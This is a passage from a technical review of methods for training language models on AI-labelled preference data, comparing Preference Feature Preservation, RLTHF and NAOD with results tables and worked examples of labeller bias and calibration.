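Kim and colleagues ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each on a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. They compared the method with Iterative DPO, which uses a separate reward model as the labeller, and with SPA, which uses the policy's implicit reward but doesn't control the features. They used GPT-4 to judge the results.

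| Policy | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.6% | 901 | 6.34 |
| One round of DPO | 9.9% | 1,409 | 6.34 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.1% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| SPA | 14.2% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| Preference Feature Preservation | 15.2% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The method limits drift. Its answers stayed short without a length penalty, whereas adding one to Iterative DPO only brought the average down to 1,689 characters. The mix of features that GPT-4o described in its responses also stayed close to that of the first DPO model, while the mixes of the other two methods moved away.

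The lead in win rate is less certain. Over three runs, Preference Feature Preservation averaged 14.6% and SPA 13.2%, a gap that could still be due to chance. The lead also depends on making the two instructions for each prompt less varied from round to round, which has little to do with preserving preferences. Without this schedule, the win rate was 12.3%, below that of Iterative DPO. Matching the original mix more strictly also lowered it to 12.3%.

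Anthropic's HHH benchmark provides stronger support because it uses human labels. It contains pairs of responses in which people marked the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Kim and colleagues checked which response each policy favoured more than the first DPO model did. The policy trained with Preference Feature Preservation favoured the one people had marked on 73.7% of pairs, and SPA's policy on only 43.7%. Four rounds of unguided self-labelling had thus moved SPA's policy slightly against human judgment. The variants of Preference Feature Preservation with lower win rates still scored between 62% and 69%, so this benefit doesn't depend on the schedule.

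The mix of preferences that the method preserves comes from AI models rather than people. Kim and colleagues call UltraFeedback human preference data, but GPT-4 supplied its labels and GPT-4o inferred the reasons behind them. If GPT-4 gave depth too much weight in the original pairs, every later round will give it about the same weight. The procedure could start from pairs labelled by people, although GPT-4o would still have to guess their reasons. Even if the overall mix is correct, individual users can get responses they don't prefer. For example, 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs, but a policy that writes paragraphs 18% of the time satisfies them only if it does so when they are the ones asking.

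## Trials of deciding which comparisons people should label

The debiased loss takes its human labels from a random sample of pairs. If the AI labeller is right about three pairs in four, three quarters of the human labels only confirm its judgement. Two recent methods try to get more from the same human effort. RLTHF sends people the pairs that the AI labeller probably got wrong, much as Liu and colleagues retrieved pairs that resembled their reward model's failures. Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD) chooses which pairs the AI labeller should judge, so that a modest number of human labels is enough to separate the labeller's bias from people's preferences.

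### RLTHF step by step

Xu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF) on the same 161,000 dialogue pairs and 93,000 summary pairs that they used to compare AI and human labels.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short list of criteria that the researchers deliberately left untuned.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The researchers subtract the labelled loser's score from the labelled winner's and sort the pairs by this gap.
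3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the other labels. A gap near zero means that the reward model found little to go on, and a strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern.
4. The method reverses the most negative labels without asking anyone. People then label pairs starting from the point where the automatic reversals stop.
5. The next reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on AI-labelled pairs with larger gaps. Early rounds leave out a wide band of doubtful pairs, and later rounds let more of them back in.
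6. The new reward model re-sorts the pairs, and the cycle repeats.

To save labels, these rounds use only a random quarter of the dataset. In each round people label 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole. The final reward model then labels every pair for DPO. Xu and colleagues stopped once people had labeled roughly 9,700 dialogue pairs (6% of the total) and 6,500 summary pairs (7%), or about one in four pairs in the sampled quarter.

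The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the DPO-tuned policy to its starting model.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries | Summaries, with GPT-4o mini as labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI labels plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
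| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Revised human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

The margin of error for a difference is about 2.2 points, so RLTHF's lead over human labels on randomly chosen comparisons is clear for dialogue and for the weaker labeller, but marginal for summaries with GPT-4o. Its lead over a full set of human labels is borderline on both tasks.

It is less clear that choosing the right pairs produced the gain. The random baseline appears only to mix its human labels in with the AI ones, whereas RLTHF also repeats each human label four times and drops doubtful pairs. An ablation on the dialogue data, with GPT-4o mini as the labeller, suggests that these two steps matter a great deal. Over five rounds, the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and dropping, the targeted labels raised it to only 75.8%, about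 the same as the 75.7% reached by running the rounds with no human labels at all. The trial lacks a comparison in which random human labels are repeated and doubtful pairs dropped in the same way.

### Corrected errors or a moved standard

Nobody labelled anything new for these experiments. The "human" answers were the revised public labels described earlier. Xu and colleagues had reversed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels because a reward model contradicted them. They wanted to keep mistaken human labels from accumulating among the doubtful pairs, which are the ones RLTHF sends to people. Because DPO did better on the revised labels, they conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

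The dialogue data certainly contained errors. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of the data and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were inaccurate. Some of those labels may still be right, because the rejected answer may have been worse. A reward model can also learn a good deal from noisy labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels at random and found that accuracy fell little until 30% to 40% of them were reversed. A model trained on the original dialogue labels could therefore be good enough to fix many of them.

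The number of reversals gives a rough check on whether they restored the majority view. By the earlier estimate, each annotator of the dialogue data departs from that view 24.5% of the time, so reversing 25% of the labels is almost exactly the right amount. For summaries, too many labels seem to have been reversed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites an agreement rate of 76% from earlier work, which implies that each annotator departs from the majority only 14% of the time. If so, at least six of every 20 reversals overturned a label that most people would have endorsed.

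Even restoring the majority view perfectly may not correct the labels. After the revision, every training label favors the response that the reward model scores higher. In the length example, where 60% of people prefer the long answer, a reward model that has learned this will reverse the other 40% of the labels and make the data unanimous. As with Dr. DPO, this is an improvement only if the minority labels were mistakes, and the win rate can't show whether they were. Unanimous labels push DPO further from its starting model whether or not they are right. The judge was also a language model, and its preferences may be closer to the reward model's than to the annotators'.

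*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency also skews labels in a particular direction. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators made the labels more consistent, but it also changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The dialogue gain of 4.7 points probably comes partly from real corrections, while the summary gain of 0.8 is within the margin of error. New annotators could determine whether the reversals are corrections by judging a random sample of the reversed pairs without seeing either label. When Liu and colleagues ran a similar check, reversals were reliable only if the reward models had been trained on good labels. The reward model here was trained on unrevised crowdworker labels.

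The revision also makes the task easier for RLTHF than it would be in practice. The method sends people the doubtful pairs, on which real annotators disagree most, but in the experiment the returned labels always agreed with one reward model. Annotators who match the majority three times in four would mislabel at least a quarter of such pairs, and training would count each mistake four times. The 6% to 7% is best read as the annotation effort required with ideal annotators.

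### How selection can undo calibration

Choosing which pairs to label can also make the AI labels worse. Developers often check an AI labeller against people on a random sample and trust it if the two match. Du and colleagues show why that agreement may not hold for pairs that an algorithm has picked.

Recall that the harm a labeller does to the reward depends on the average of $\delta X$, its discrepancy on a pair times the difference in features between the responses. Let $\omega$ be how many times as common a pair is among the selected pairs as in the ordinary pool. Then

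$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[\delta X] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\delta X] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\big[(\omega-1)\,\delta X\big].$$

The first term on the right is zero if the errors cancel across the pool, but the second is zero only if selection is unrelated to the errors.

Suppose half the pool is requests for advice and half is factual questions. Each pair has a long answer and a short one, with $X = 1$ for the extra length. People prefer the long answer 60% of the time on both kinds of question. The labeller picks it 70% of the time on advice and 50% on factual questions, so $\delta$ is +0.1 for advice and −0.1 for factual questions. Over a random sample, the labeller picks the long answer 60% of the time, just as people do.

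Now the developer applies a common rule and concentrates on pairs where the labeller is least decided. These are the factual questions, which rise from 50% to 80% of the data, so $\omega$ is 1.6 for them and 0.4 for advice. The second term is

$$0.5\,(0.6)(-0.1) + 0.5\,(-0.6)(0.1) = -0.06.$$

The labeller has not changed, but the labels now favour the long answer 54% of the time. With a penalty $\beta$ of 0.25, the tuned policy writes long answers 65.5% of the time, instead of the 83.5% it would reach with human labels.

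A stricter check would detect this labeller's error, because when it gives a probability of 70%, people choose the long answer only 60% of the time. But even a labeller that passes the stricter check on the whole pool can be miscalibrated on the selected pairs. Suppose people prefer the long answer 70% of the time on advice, 50% on factual questions and 60% overall. A labeller that always gives 60% is then perfectly calibrated on the pool. On the selected pairs, people would prefer the long answer 54% of the time, so the labeller's estimate would be six points too high.

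### Discounting pairs that cannot separate preference from bias

NAOD handles this by modelling the bias while it chooses pairs. Du and colleagues assume that people prefer the first response with probability $\sigma(X^\top\theta)$, where $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and that the labeller picks it with probability

$$\sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a).$$

$W$ describes the features that the labeller's bias responds to, and $a$ is the strength of the bias. Statisticians call $a$ a nuisance parameter, since nobody wants it for its own sake but the estimate of $\theta$ depends on it. Human labels carry information about $\theta$ alone. An AI label reflects the reward and the bias together, so some of what it seems to reveal about people may really concern the labeller. What remains after allowing for this is the effective information

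$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the apparent information about the reward, $D$ the information about the bias and $C$ the overlap between them. NAOD chooses the set of pairs that minimises $\tfrac12\,\text{tr}(G\,I_{\text{eff}}^{-1})$. The matrix $G$ gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the policy more.

One of Du and colleagues' constructions shows how much the overlap can matter. In one kind of pair, the responses differ by 4 units in length and 2 in the bias feature, and in the other by 2 and −4. An AI label on the first kind provides 4 units of apparent information about people's taste for length, and a label on the second provides only 1, so a design that ignores overlap selects only the first kind. But then length and the bias feature always occur in the same ratio, and people who like length would produce the same labels as a biased labeller.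 The overlap term is $2^2/1 = 4$, which cancels all the apparent information. NAOD puts a third of its labels on the second kind. This reduces the apparent information to 3 units, but the overlap term falls to 0.22, leaving 2.78 units. With equal numbers of human and AI labels, the expected policy loss is 2.1 times as high under the design that ignores overlap as under NAOD.

### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

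Du and colleagues then used an archive of 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), each with a human vote and the probabilities that 17 AI judges had given. They tried 15 budgets, combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI labels, on each of 15 random splits of the data. The human labels came from a separate, randomly chosen set of comparisons. The competing rules differed only in which pairs the AI judge labelled.

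| Rule for choosing AI-labelled pairs | Proxy policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal, a standard design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Matched design, which ignores overlap | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's proxy regret is 29.1% lower than that of the matched design, and NAOD did better on 14 of the 15 splits. Regret should measure how much worse a policy is than the best policy under people's true preferences. Nobody knows those preferences, so Du and colleagues used a reward fitted to 8,575 earlier human votes instead. They also calculated the policies from the rewards as probabilities over existing responses, without training a language model. The learned and reference rewards use the same two features, so this regret can't reflect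 anything people care about beyond those features. Accuracy on real votes doesn't have this limitation, and by that measure NAOD's advantage over the matched design was 0.06 percentage points.

The gain was largest, about 50%, with the fewest labels (32 human and 256 AI), and it shrank as AI labels were added. Three of the 17 judges, a version of Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning and two community-tuned models called Dolphin, accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain. For these three, the bias was hard to tell apart from the reward. There was essentially no gain for Llama 3 70B Instruct. A developer with a strong current labeller would probably gain less than the headline figure, although none of the judges was recent enough to test this.

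The low human budgets are also somewhat misleading, because they exclude the 8,575 earlier votes that NAOD needs to learn the bias features and another 128 used to initialise the estimates. Together, these are 17 times the largest budget and about as many labels as RLTHF used on dialogue. However, people can supply them all in advance on ordinary pairs, and the same labels can serve several AI labellers, whereas RLTHF needs its labels in rounds, on difficult pairs, with a new reward model trained between rounds.

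### When the AI labeller is confidently wrong

An AI labeller's own confidence is an unreliable guide to which comparisons people should label, because many of its errors come with high confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors on the benchmark RewardBench, and 25% on JudgeBench, had a stated confidence of at least 90%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% and 68%. Asking other models doesn't help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three stronger language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by JEV, a judge that returns only probabilities.

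RLTHF uses a reward model to compare each label with the labels on similar pairs, so it can find an isolated mistake even when the labeller stated high confidence. This works only if most labels on similar pairs are correct. If the labeller wrongly chooses the longer answer on 75% of the pairs in which the shorter one is better, the reward model learns to score the longer answer higher by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The wrong labels then have a gap of +1.1 and look trustworthy, while the correct ones have a gap of −1.1 and look like errors. People would spend their time confirming labels that were already right, and the automatic step could reverse some of those labels before anyone saw them.

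As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data, and the developer rewrites the labeller's instructions if agreement is low. For the dialogue data, that sample is at most about 160 pairs. If the labeller is always wrong on one kind of request that makes up 5% of the trusted pairs, a sample of 160 would include about eight of them. Agreement could still be 95%, so nobody would suspect a problem.

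*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) sets aside part of the checking budget for confident labels. The model answers each problem eight times and treats its most frequent answer as the preferred one. Among the problems it answered consistently, the method selects for checking those least like the problems the model is known to have solved. By the fourth round, 83% to 87% of the labels selected this way were wrong, far more than in a random selection. This is encouraging, but the checker was GPT-5 with reference answers, and the tasks were mathematics and physics. Questions of taste have no reference answers, and the labeller does not necessarily get unusual requests wrong.

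Confidence makes little difference to NAOD, because its human labels don't depend on how sure the labeller is, and a strong, consistent lean is just a large value of $a$. But it needs the earlier votes to reveal the form of the bias. In a simulation where Du and colleagues left the bias out of the model, the design looked better than the correct one by its own criterion (0.39 against 0.69), but its actual policy loss was 27.6 against 0.70. A labeller that goes wrong only on a new kind of request could cause the same failure without any sign of it in the method's own figures. If the bias can take any form, only the human labels carry information about people's preferences.

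Reserving part of the budget for random pairs would partly protect both methods. With 1,000 random human labels, a blind spot covering 5% of the pairs would receive about 50. That is enough to show that people consistently disagree with the labeller there, if someone examines those pairs separately.
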